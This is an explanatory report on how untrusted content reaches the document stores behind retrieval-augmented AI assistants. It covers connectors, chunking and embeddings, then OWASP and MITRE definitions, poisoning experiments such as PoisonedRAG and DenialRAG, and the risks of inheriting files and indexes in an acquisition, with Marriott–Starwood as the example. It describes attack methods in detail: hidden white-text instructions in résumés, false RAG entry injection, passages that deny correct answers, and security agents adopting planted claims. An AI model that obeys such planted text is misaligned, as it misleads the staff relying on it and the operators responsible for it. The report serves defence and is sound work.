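# How untrusted content enters the document stores behind retrieval-augmented AI systems, and how to control each route

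## How documents enter a retrieval system and what counts as contamination

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by continuing patterns it learned in training. On its own, it has no access to a company's internal rules or to anything that changed after its training. RAG supplies this information without retraining the model, so organisations use it for staff helpdesks, customer support and searches through contracts or medical guidelines.

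A retrieval system searches a knowledge base, which consists of documents, the passages cut from them, the numbers that represent those passages, and the metadata attached to each. Anything in the knowledge base can appear in an answer. The model has little means of checking this content, and the user usually sees only the finished reply, perhaps with the name of a source document.

### One policy, from file to answer

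Suppose a company's finance department writes a travel-expenses policy that caps hotel bills at €170 a night and saves it as a PDF on a shared drive. Later, an employee asks the company's AI assistant how much they can spend on a hotel. There are seven steps between saving the file and the assistant's answer.

Documents are first collected by a connector, a program that visits the drive on a schedule and copies every new or changed file. It usually doesn't check whether a file is the approved policy, a draft, or something else with a similar name. The write path, meaning any sequence of steps by which a person, program or file can add to or change the knowledge base, therefore starts well before the database. Everybody who can save a file in that folder can write to the knowledge base, and most of them won't know it. If the system also indexes web pages or a shared mailbox, so can the owner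 of each page and anyone who emails that mailbox. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes an entry on working out which sources a RAG system indexes, either from its public documentation or by questioning the system and watching for mentions of outside sources.

A text extractor then turns the PDF into plain text, which can differ from the page a reviewer sees. MITRE lists small type, text in the background colour, hidden elements in web pages and document metadata among the places where an attacker can put words that a human reviewer will miss. Extraction can also introduce errors, such as reading a scanned 170 as 110 or running the columns of a table together. Both kinds of discrepancy pass through unnoticed unless somebody compares the extracted text with the visible page.

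Next, a program cuts the text into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, which the system stores and retrieves. This step can introduce errors even without an attacker. For example, an old policy may have "superseded, for reference only" printed on its cover. After chunking, that warning appears only in the first chunk, so the clause with the hotel cap looks like a current rule. People rarely read the chunks because the pipeline is designed so that they don't have to.

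An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, or vector, which is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred to a few thousand long. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Normally the company's own software computes the vectors, but many vector databases also accept precomputed ones supplied with the text, for instance when one department imports an index that another built. In that case, whoever computed the vectors has also written to the store. The database typically checks that each vector has the right length, but not that it was computed from the accompanying text.

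The vector store keeps each vector with its chunk and metadata such as file name, author and date. The ingestion software has credentials to write to the store, and so do administrators, maintenance scripts and backup-restore jobs. Much of the metadata comes from the file itself, so the person who made the file also supplied its author and date. A provenance record, which independently documents where an entry came from and who admitted it, exists only if someone built the pipeline to create one.

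When the employee's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and the store returns the k chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. This is top-k retrieval, and k is small, often five or ten. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Real vectors are long, but two-number vectors are enough to show the idea. Let the question be (0.6, 0.8), the hotel clause (0.8, 0.6) and a clause on car mileage (1, 0), all of length 1. The hotel clause scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the mileage clause scores 0.6, so with k = 1 only the hotel clause goes to the model. The calculation does not take truth, date or authority into account. A rejected draft that proposed a €400 cap will score about as well as the policy because it covers the same subject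 in nearly the same words.

Finally, the software puts the retrieved chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its reply. Operators can label the chunks as reference material, but the labels are just more text in the prompt, so a sentence inside a chunk can still work as a command. This last step can also feed back into the first, because some systems save notes from conversations and use them later. MITRE describes how an attacker can plant lasting entries in such a memory, either through ordinary chat or through a document the model processes.

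### Four kinds of bad entry

A knowledge base is contaminated when it contains content that nobody should rely on, whether someone planted it or it got there by accident. Accurate but confidential material, such as a password in an old memo, is a separate problem because the harm comes from who can read it.

The simplest contamination is a false fact. For example, a file in the folder wrongly gives the hotel cap as €400. The text is grammatical and on topic, and neither a malware scanner nor a filter for suspicious commands would flag it, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the file with another source.

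Outdated and contradictory facts are more awkward, since each document may have been right when it was written. If the 2023 policy with its €140 cap stays on the drive beside the current one, both score highly, and the answer depends on which chunks the system retrieves and how the model resolves the conflict. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls contradictions between combined sources "federation knowledge conflicts" in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The same entry covers a conflict within the model, which may keep answering from its training when the store holds newer information.

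A hidden instruction is text in a document that its author wants the model to follow as a command. Security researchers also call it indirect prompt injection. In OWASP's example, a job applicant submits a résumé containing white text on a white background, which the recruitment system extracts and stores with the rest. When a recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the concealed instruction and recommends an unqualified candidate. An instruction in ordinary black type on page 40 of an appendix might go unread just as easily. While a false hotel cap mostly damages answers about hotels, an instruction can affect anything the system can do, including sending email or opening files if the operator has connected those functions.

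A vector can also fail to match its text. For example, an entry might pair a harmless paragraph about rail fares with a vector close to those of questions about hotels. A reviewer who reads the paragraph will find nothing wrong with it, but the entry can turn up in searches about hotels and push the real hotel clause out of the top k. An attacker can cause this mismatch by supplying vectors directly. It can also happen by accident, when someone edits a chunk without updating its vector, or when a company changes its embedding model and recomputes only part of the store. Re-embedding, or recomputing the vectors from the text, exposes the mismatch.

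In what MITRE calls false RAG entry injection, an ordinary document contains a passage that imitates the format in which the system presents retrieved documents. The model then treats that part of the chunk as a separate document, possibly with a title, author and date chosen by the attacker. The store has an entry only for the document that contains the passage, so monitoring tools register a single normal entry and nobody can delete the false document directly.

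Poisoning is deliberate contamination, meant to change what the system answers or does. OWASP also uses "data poisoning" for accidents, but the narrower sense is more useful. A poisoner writes passages to be retrieved for particular questions, so a handful may be enough, while many accidental errors never match a question that anyone asks. It is hard to tell poisoning from an accident by the entry alone. A €400 cap in a stray file could be fraud, a typo or a figure for another country, and in each case it misleads the employee into overspending. Even a hidden instruction can be accidental, if the connector picks up a staff guide to writing chatbot prompts and its sample commands reach the model.

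### Why a poisoned store differs from poisoned training data

In the wider AI literature, "data poisoning" usually refers to an attack on training data. The attacker plants examples in that data, and they influence the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, during training. Deleting the bad examples afterwards does not change the trained model, so the developer has to retrain it or find some way to train the effect out.

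A knowledge base can be contaminated or cleaned faster than a model can be retrained. An attacker who saves a file today can affect answers as soon as the connector has run, without accessing or training the model. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, points out that an injection in a RAG collection outlives the session and affects every later interaction that reads from that store. But once the owner deletes the entry, the next question is answered from a clean store, provided that no copy survives in a cache, a summary or a backup.

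Both catalogues treat the two problems separately. OWASP has a separate entry, LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning, for manipulated pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data, and MITRE lists training data poisoning as its own technique. The problems overlap slightly. A tampered embedding model is a training problem that affects retrieval, and a dataset published for training may end up in a search index instead.

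### What OWASP and MITRE define, and what changed in 2026

Poisoning is one of five risks in OWASP's entry. The others are unauthorised access, leaks and conflicts where several users or sources share a database, reconstruction of source text from vectors, and side effects on how the model responds, such as reduced empathy. OWASP lists four origins for poisoned data: insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers. It doesn't explain them, but insiders are presumably people with legitimate access, and unverified providers could be anything from a scraped website to a research repository. Data seeding probably means the bulk load that fills a new store. Prompts can bring in poisoned data if the system saves what users type.

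OWASP (2026) dates the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses moved from eighth place to ninth, so the label is now LLM09:2026. Invicti describes the scope as unchanged. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, describes the entry as covering the technology beneath RAG, AI memory and semantic search, and includes poisoned retrieval results among the dangers. The four origins come from the 2025 text.

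The drop of one place is weak evidence about how common contamination is. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote of practitioners accounted for 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents accounted for the rest. The incident data can also understate a risk. Prompt injection stayed first although few recorded incidents involve it, which OWASP attributes to teams' efforts to block it. Misinformation rose two places because the incident record ranked it near the top. A wrong answer that came from a superseded policy would probably be logged as misinformation unless somebody traced it back to the store.

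MITRE's definition covers only deliberate acts. It defines RAG poisoning (technique AML.T0070, created on 12 March 2025) as injecting malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, in order to contaminate later conversations through the search results. An attacker may place manipulated documents in a location that the system indexes, and may write them so that they always surface for a specific question. The content can be false or misleading information, hidden instructions or false RAG entries. MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". It reserves "realized" for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, such as publishing poisoned AI artifacts, a category that includes models, datasets and agent tools.

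A company that used only MITRE's definition would look for documents planted by intruders but not for its own 2023 travel policy.

### Five routes into the store

OWASP advises organisations to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. This is sensible but incomplete, because trust usually rests on a single check and the source can change afterwards. MITRE documents two ways attackers exploit this. In a "rug pull", they publish a sound component, wait until people have adopted it and then push a malicious update, because most scrutiny comes before adoption. They can also register the former name of a deleted or renamed account on a public repository, so that old links fetch their files instead of the originals. Even on routes that involve no outside publisher, the store's contents sometimes differ from what somebody once checked.

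| Route | What arrives | The assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition of another company | Its documents, sometimes with a finished index | The previous owner checked this material, by standards like ours |
| Web scraping | Pages that other people own and can edit | The page that the crawler fetched is the page that somebody approved |
| Downloaded datasets and papers | Files from public repositories and publishers | Publication, popularity or a familiar name amounts to verification |
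| Restored backups and snapshots | The store as it stood at an earlier date | Data that was ours and in use before is safe to use again |
| Accounts with write access | Uploads, edits and automated changes | Permission to write means that the content is right |

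## What a contaminated passage must do to change an answer

To change an answer, a false passage must be among the few that the system retrieves for a question, and the model must then follow it over the other retrieved passages and over what it learned in training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The paper covers deliberate attacks, but an out-of-date travel policy must also meet both conditions before it can mislead an employee.

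### The two conditions as formulas

Let D be the chunks already in the store, P the contaminated chunks, p one chunk in P, and q the question. The retrieval condition is:

p ∈ TopK(q, D ∪ P)

For p to be retrieved, fewer than k other chunks can be more similar to q than p is. Normally p has to be about the same subject as the question, unless its vector does not match its text.

The generation condition, with r for the wrong answer, is:

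LLM(q, TopK(q, D ∪ P)) = r

The model has to answer r after receiving the question and all k retrieved chunks, including any that are correct. An outside attacker can't check this in advance without knowing what else the store holds, so Zou and colleagues aimed instead for passages that make a model answer r when given no other chunks, which is simpler to test. Such a passage is more likely to work alongside other chunks, but it can still fail.

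The attack success rate covers both conditions, because it counts only the questions to which the model gives the attacker's answer. Some definitions, such as the one in *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), count a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns a planted document. That definition is useful for triggering an alarm, but it overstates the damage. As a control, Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the target question. The retriever returned virtually all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 2–6% of the questions.

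### A worked example

Suppose the employee from the travel-expenses case asks about the hotel cap again, with k = 5. The correct figure is €170, but someone has planted one or more passages that give it as €400. The similarity scores here are made up.

| Chunk | Similarity to the question | Rank, nothing planted | Rank, one planted | Rank, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cap, version 1 | 0.90 | – | 1 | 1 |
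| False cap, version 2 | 0.88 | – | – | 2 |
| False cap, version 3 | 0.87 | – | – | 3 |
| Current policy, hotel clause | 0.86 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| False cap, version 4 | 0.85 | – | – | 5 |
| False cap, version 5 | 0.83 | – | – | 6 |
| Staff FAQ on hotels | 0.82 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Booking-tool guide | 0.78 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Conference travel note | 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Meal allowances | 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

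The model receives only the chunks ranked 1 to 5. With one planted passage, it still receives the real policy, the FAQ, the booking guide and the conference note. With five, it receives four of the planted passages and the policy, which is the only correct chunk left. The FAQ, which may well have repeated the €170 figure, drops to seventh.

Suppose these chunks belong to a store of 10,000, and the company adds ten million more on payroll, engineering and sales, none of which scores above 0.71 for this question. The five planted passages shrink from 0.05% of the store to 0.00005%, but the model receives the same five chunks as before. Adding five correct hotel passages that score above 0.90 would push out every planted one. A larger store tends to hold more passages on any given subject, so size can help indirectly, but the result depends on how many correct passages score well for that particular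 question. Because planted text can reach the model even when it is a tiny share of the store, random spot checks are a weak way to find it. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random chunks out of ten million has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing any of the five.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts in a store of millions

Zou and colleagues tested this with three public question-answering datasets, each with its own store: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). From each dataset they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. Five texts are fewer than two per million even in the smallest store. The attacker could not read the store or query the model that wrote the answers. In the stricter version, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever.

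In that stricter version, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The rates for seven other models of the time, including GPT-4, were between 88% and 98%. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 94–100%, so the larger store gave no visible protection.

These were close to ideal conditions for an attacker, since five planted texts could fill all five places in the prompt. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts in the prompt were planted. Depending on the dataset, the attack succeeded on 44–54% of questions with one planted text, 64–76% with two, 78–84% with three, and 88–93% with four. If those rates carried over to the hotel example, an attack would succeed about half the time with one false passage and about nine times in ten with four.

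*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The figures don't support quite so strict a rule, because the attack still worked about half the time when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. However, some of the other four may not have contained the answer, since the system answered only 70–83% of the target questions correctly even before the attack. On a question that the store covers well, one planted text would probably work less than half the time.

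Out of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3%, and no answer changed. This makes targeted poisoning hard to notice from general quality scores. A company could measure its assistant's accuracy every week and see no drop unless the test included the hotel question.

### One document per question

All eight of those models are now old, and planting five texts on one subject gives a reviewer five chances to notice. Two 2026 studies allowed the attacker only one document per question.

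In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented each false answer as a recent correction, supported by invented events and endorsements. They drew 100 questions from each of the same three datasets and tested two small Llama models and two small Qwen models, with k = 5. The attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO.

Those figures come from very small stores. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages associated with the chosen questions: 115–127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. Adding 100 planted documents made nearly half of the Natural Questions store false. More importantly, the sampling removed most of the passages that would have competed for the top five. On MS-MARCO, the retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of the questions, so most of the attack's failures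 there seem to have happened at retrieval.

The results are also noisy. With the same model, retriever and dataset, the attack scored 88% in the main experiment and 71% in a comparison of four retrievers, where rates across all datasets ranged from 54% to 79%. The 17-point gap between the 88% and 71% scores is larger than any of the attack's leads over its rivals, which were 0–11 points. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and claim no statistical significance. The results support the conclusion that one document can often be enough against a small model, but not that this attack design is better than the others.

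Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran a more informative test in *DenialRAG*. Their planted passage, at most 100 words long, names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. They kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so every success was a change from a correct answer. They compared several one-document designs on eight models, using the Contriever retriever with k = 5. The table gives the range of success rates across the three datasets for five of the models.

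| Model | Passage denies the correct answer | Passage presents the false answer as an update | Passage tells the model what to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86–94% | 70–85% | 41–57% |
| GPT-4o | 41–61% | 36–57% | 36–59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 48–60% | 46–60% | 34–43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62–77% | 80–91% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31–44% | 69–91% | 53–57% |

Larger and newer models resisted the denial better. Its average success rate fell from 84% on the four cheaper models to 53% on the four that Zhurekbay and colleagues class as frontier models. But GPT-5.2 followed the direct instruction on nearly every question, far more often than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5, the model most resistant to the denial, still accepted most of the false updates. Some of these numbers may be too high, because the scoring counts any reply that contains the wrong answer, even one that rejects it.

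False updates probably work because a model cannot check a claim that the answer changed last month, whereas it can compare "the answer is not 23" with what it learned in training. RAG exists so that the model will accept information newer than its training data. These benchmarks ask about public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television season, which a large model may remember. No model has learned a private firm's hotel cap in training, so a model would accept a false one more often than the benchmark rates suggest, unless the real policy is also in the prompt.

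### Security agents that act on what they read

A contaminated passage can matter more when a system acts on it than when the system only answers test questions. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied AI security agents, programs in which a language model investigates software for weaknesses and can run tools. Their agent searched a store of 8,651 write-ups by security researchers. They added single write-ups, each containing a false technical claim, and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on that claim. They used 11 practice challenges and 11 real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

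When the planted write-up was the only source on the disputed point, the agent adopted the claim in all 23 runs across Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous real vulnerabilities, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, but adopted seven of the eight about real vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database Redis, citing specific knowledge of the software. An earlier Claude model had accepted that claim.

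In some of the successful cases, the agent decided that a real vulnerability was harmless, or abandoned the correct line of investigation for one that led nowhere. A company that relied on such an agent to decide what to repair could leave a serious vulnerability unfixed.

Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. The agent rejects claims that the available code contradicts. Whether it rejects claims that only background knowledge can refute depends on the model, and it usually accepts claims about how outside software behaves at runtime. In one challenge the agent retrieved the planted write-up, read the program's source code and dropped the claim. Instructing the agent to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones cut adoption in five challenges from 100% to about zero, but this works only if the agent has a better alternative.

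The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Park and colleagues assigned claims to these levels partly by looking at which ones the models had adopted, so the levels were partly bound to match the results. They also withheld correct write-ups when they needed the planted one to stand alone, which is realistic for a vulnerability published yesterday but not for one with hundreds of articles about it.

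### Chunking, reranking and correct documents

Most of the attacks above targeted a simple retriever that passed the whole texts closest to the question straight to the model. Many real systems first split documents into chunks, and some add a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved chunk and keeps the best few.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the difference. Against a retriever alone, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84–93% of questions across three datasets and six models. With chunking and reranking added, it succeeded on 12–17%. Cutting a document can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that carries the false answer. Nie and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio:

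retention = highest similarity(q, c) among the document's chunks / similarity(q, whole document)

When PoisonedRAG's documents were split into 128-character chunks, the best chunk kept a median of 32% of its document's similarity to the question. A reranker then tends to discard chunks that don't answer the question clearly.

This protection is weaker than the drop suggests. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for such pipelines that succeeded on 89–96% of questions. Their chunks were also only 128 to 512 characters long, or about 20 to 80 words, and chunks of several hundred words would often keep a short planted passage whole. A reranker ranks passages by how directly they answer the question, not by whether they are true. The superseded hotel clause answers as directly as the current one, so neither step helps much against accidental contamination.

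Rewording the question may also weaken an attack. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve the success of existing attacks. When Zou and colleagues reworded their target questions, success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, and rewording did little in many of the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The effect probably depends on how closely the attacker fitted the passage to one exact wording. Like Nie and colleagues, Hu and colleagues then built an attack that copes with both problems, so a low score for an old attack is weak evidence of how well a pipeline would resist a new one.

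Retrieving correct documents that address the false claim protects an answer better than retrieving more text, which is not enough by itself. When Zhurekbay and colleagues kept the planted passage in the prompt and raised the total from 1 passage to 20, attack success stayed at 87–93% on Mistral-7B and 83–90% on a small Llama model. PoisonedRAG weakened when Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, but its five texts, then about a tenth of the prompt, still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Park and colleagues found that the agent adopted the false claim substantially less often when it could retrieve correct write-ups on the same point, and that searching more widely did not help when no such write-ups existed. For the hotel question, one chunk with the sentence "the cap is €170 and has not changed" probably protects the answer better than 19 extra chunks about travel.

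### Who can write to the store

All these success rates start from a passage that is already in the store. The chance that an attack changes an answer has three parts:

P(answer changes) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved, if admitted) × P(followed, if retrieved)

The experiments set P(admitted) to 1, so they measure only what happens once the passage is in the store. The denial passage succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions. An attacker's overall chance of success would still be 44% on a wiki they can edit freely, but it would fall to 0.44% if they had only a 1% chance of getting the passage into a carefully curated store.

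The main objection to research on RAG poisoning is that it generally assumes the attacker can write to the document store. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) make this point in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, calling the assumption "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". They instead study agents that search the open web, where anyone can add a comment to a page that the agents read. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave the question of access outside their study. Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker by what they can see of the model and the data, but not by whether they can write to the store.

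Researchers who defend the assumption mostly name places where it holds. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, fake news sites and insiders at a company. *Architecture Matters* (2026) lists editing a wiki page, uploading to a shared repository and compromising a source further upstream. These are real but distinct write paths, and the average company does not have all of them.

Whether an attacker needs an employee's access depends on the store, and an operator can only tell by listing the write paths. If the assistant indexes only the finance folder, the attacker needs that access, but if it also indexes a shared mailbox, the attacker can add a passage by sending an email. To change an answer, the attacker also has to guess the question and, for a denial passage, know the correct answer. An insider usually knows both. An outsider can easily guess that somebody will ask about hotel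 caps, but would struggle to target a question about an unannounced project.

The objection also applies only to attackers. For an accidental entry such as the 2023 travel policy, P(admitted) is already 1.

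## Documents and indexes taken over in an acquisition

An acquisition can make it almost certain that another company's entire archive will be admitted to the document store. Once the deal closes, the buyer owns the seller's files, so its connectors can index them as internal material, even though any checks on them were done by the seller. The buyer's staff would be wary of an unfamiliar website, but they have little reason to be wary of documents their own group now owns.

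### What the buyer receives

The buyer usually gets file shares, wikis, support ticket archives, connectors and service accounts (accounts that programs use to log in). If the seller ran its own AI assistant, the buyer may also get a finished vector store. Most of these depend on the seller's staff directory, the database of its accounts and groups, and lose information when separated from it.

The record of who wrote each document is the first thing lost in the transfer. A file server typically records a file's owner as an account number, which no longer identifies anyone once the seller's directory closes. Some copying tools instead list the migration account as the owner of every file. Exporting a support ticket archive with each ticket as one block of text mixes the support team's replies with customers' messages, so outsiders' claims can look like company guidance.

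Edit history is usually stored in the application, not in the document, so a wiki export may contain only the latest version of each page. The buyer can read that the hotel cap is €210, but cannot see who last changed it or when.

Permissions can go wrong whether or not they transfer to the new system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on mergers (2019) warns that many systems have no built-in way to transfer access control lists, which specify who can read or change each file, and that the new system's rules may give people more access than intended. If the lists do transfer, old mistakes transfer too, such as a contractor's leftover write access to the finance folder.

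An acquired vector store may arrive without the name of its embedding model, or even without the source documents. Connectors are easy to overlook because they look like settings, but one that copies content from a supplier's portal every night will keep doing so under the new owner.

### A compromise that comes with the purchase

Suppose an intruder has had access to the seller's wiki for a year and has changed the bank details on a page of payment instructions. The buyer copies the wiki, the buyer's connector indexes the page, and the assistant starts giving out the wrong account number, all without the intruder having to enter the buyer's network. If the buyer also connects the two networks, the intruder may be able to reach the buyer's own document store. The Australian guidance warns that a compromise that predates a merger can spread when the organisations exchange data or connect systems.

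Marriott's purchase of the hotel group Starwood shows how long an inherited compromise can last. The compromise was a theft of guest data, not a case of RAG contamination, and the regulators' accounts do not describe intruders altering documents. *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc* (2024), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2014 | Intruders compromise a Starwood web server and install malware |
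| 16 November 2015 | Marriott announces the purchase |
| 20 November 2015 | Starwood discloses a different breach, which exposed payment card data of more than 40,000 customers |
| 23 September 2016 | The purchase closes |
| 7 September 2018 | Marriott's system detects an attempt to export guest data |
| 10 September 2018 | The intruders export more data |

The intruders went undetected in Starwood's network for more than four years, nearly two of them under Marriott's ownership. Marriott reviewed Starwood's security in the ten months before the acquisition closed, including the failures behind a breach that Starwood had disclosed, but did not find this separate breach. It then spent two years integrating some of Starwood's systems into its own network, and the intruders were in Starwood's network for most of that time.

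By the end, the intruders had installed malware on more than 480 systems at 58 locations, obtained administrators' credentials and compromised 339 million guest records. With that access, they could presumably have edited documents as well as copied them. The FTC also alleges that poor logging kept the companies from determining what the intruders had taken. Poor logging would also have made it hard to tell which documents had changed, so a company in that position would have no sound basis for choosing which inherited documents its assistant could use.

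The complaint contains only allegations, but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also traced the attack to 2014. According to the ICO's announcement, reprinted by WiredGov as *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*, the fine covers only the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect. Marriott argued that it had followed industry rules for payment systems, but the ICO replied that this did not reduce Marriott's responsibility for the other personal data it held (Clifford Chance, *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty*, 2020). A security review is even less likely to cover a wiki of travel rules than it is to cover guest records.

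### Two valid policies, one question

The second failure can happen without an intruder. Suppose the company with the €170 hotel cap buys a smaller firm that pays up to €210 and calls it an "accommodation allowance". Both policies are current, and each is correct for its own staff until the group agrees on a single rule. The buyer indexes both sets of documents with one embedding model. These invented scores show what happens when two employees word the same question differently, with k = 5.

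| Chunk | Cap it gives | "How much can I spend on a hotel?" | "What is my accommodation allowance?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's policy | €170 | **0.86** | **0.79** |
| Buyer's hotel FAQ | €170 | **0.84** | 0.77 |
| Buyer's booking guide | – | **0.80** | 0.74 |
| Buyer's conference note | – | **0.79** | 0.72 |
| Seller's policy | €210 | **0.85** | **0.88** |
| Seller's staff handbook | €210 | 0.78 | **0.86** |
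| Seller's travel-agent instructions | €210 | 0.76 | **0.84** |
| Seller's relocation guide | – | 0.71 | **0.81** |

Bold scores mark the five chunks that reach the model. For the first wording, the two policies' scores are only 0.01 apart, and the prompt contains two chunks that give €170 and one that gives €210. For the second, three chunks give €210 and one gives €170. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the more of the prompt a false answer occupied, the more often the model gave it. A model would therefore probably answer €170 to the first question and €210 to the second, although neither employee did anything unusual.

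Checking each document against its source would not catch a conflict between the buyer's policy and the seller's, because both documents are accurate. A rule that prefers the newest document fails too, since the seller may have updated its policy last month for its own staff. The right answer depends on which company employs the person asking, and the system can't tell that from the question.

A good answer would say that there are two caps and explain who each applies to. The available measurements suggest that models often don't do this. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 questions along with web pages that disagreed. They split each answer into claims and checked every claim against every page. For between 50% and 56% of the claims, at least one page supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. Asking for a balanced answer changed that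 share by less than two percentage points, and the strongest version of the request made it slightly worse for Qwen3-32B.

The models were fairly small (the other two were GPT-5.4-Mini and GPT-5.4-Nano), and many of the questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The 50–56% figure is therefore a poor estimate for hotel caps, but it does suggest that telling the assistant in the prompt to mention disagreements is a weak safeguard.

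Two 2026 benchmarks are closer to company records, although both use simulated data. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) simulates the workspaces of 30 projects and reports that AI agents struggle when chats, emails, reports and slides give different versions of the same information. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions for which a newer document replaces an older one, and notes that a system that retrieves only the older one will report outdated information as fact. After a merger, however, both documents can be in force, so retrieving both is necessary but not enough.

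### Two embedding models in one index

The third failure occurs when the buyer copies the seller's vectors into its own index. Each embedding model arranges texts differently, so distances are meaningful only between vectors from the same model.

The two-number vectors from the first section show why. The question was (0.6, 0.8), the hotel clause (0.8, 0.6) and the mileage clause (1, 0). Suppose the seller's model arranges texts exactly as the buyer's does, but rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The seller's own hotel clause is then (−0.6, 0.8) and its mileage clause (0, 1). Inside the seller's system nothing is wrong, because the question rotates as well and the scores are still 0.96 and 0.6. In the combined index, the buyer's model embeds the question, and the scores become:

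- buyer's hotel clause: 0.96
- seller's mileage clause: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- buyer's mileage clause: 0.60
- seller's hotel clause: 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28

The seller's hotel clause comes last, behind two clauses about car mileage. Real models differ by much more than a rotation.

A search fails noticeably if the two embedding models produce vectors of different lengths, but it keeps returning results if the lengths match. Lim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Vector Retrieval across Heterogeneous VectorDBs*, point out that relevant passages can then get low scores and drop out of the top k. A buyer searching for the seller's travel policy might wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

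Even two versions of one embedding model can be incompatible. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, embedded the same questions with versions 1 and 1.5 of two model families and searched documents embedded with version 1.5. For BGE, the two top-10 lists shared only 48–64% of their results. For GTE, whose architecture had changed between versions, they shared none. The buyer therefore needs to know the exact version of the embedding model that the seller used.

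Some researchers avoid re-embedding by training an adapter, a small program that translates vectors from one model's space into another's. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, found that searching an old index with a new model's vectors kept only 59–72% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents found) on three text collections, and that adapters restored it to 95–99%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, got much worse results. In one typical upgrade, the best of five adapter types reached 64% of the new model's recall, but an adapter needed 94.7% to match the old model.

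The test material may explain part of the gap. Vejendla trained the adapters on documents and also used documents as search queries. The main collections Zhao and colleagues tested use real questions, which are closer to what employees type, so their result is the safer one to plan around.

### Controls, from inventory to closing old accounts

There is very little guidance on taking over documents and indexes in an acquisition. The Australian guidance covers mergers but not AI. Guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies (NSA, 2025) advises organisations to verify datasets before using them, record their provenance and consider asking providers to certify that the datasets contain no known compromised data. It mentions mergers once, as a possible cause of data drift, a gradual change in the data that a system receives.

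A seller can certify only what it knows, so in 2016 Starwood could have certified honestly that it knew of no other breach. There seems to be no public case of a RAG store contaminated through an acquisition, and no measurement of how often two companies' merged documents contradict each other. The order of steps below is an inference from general merger guidance and retrieval experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

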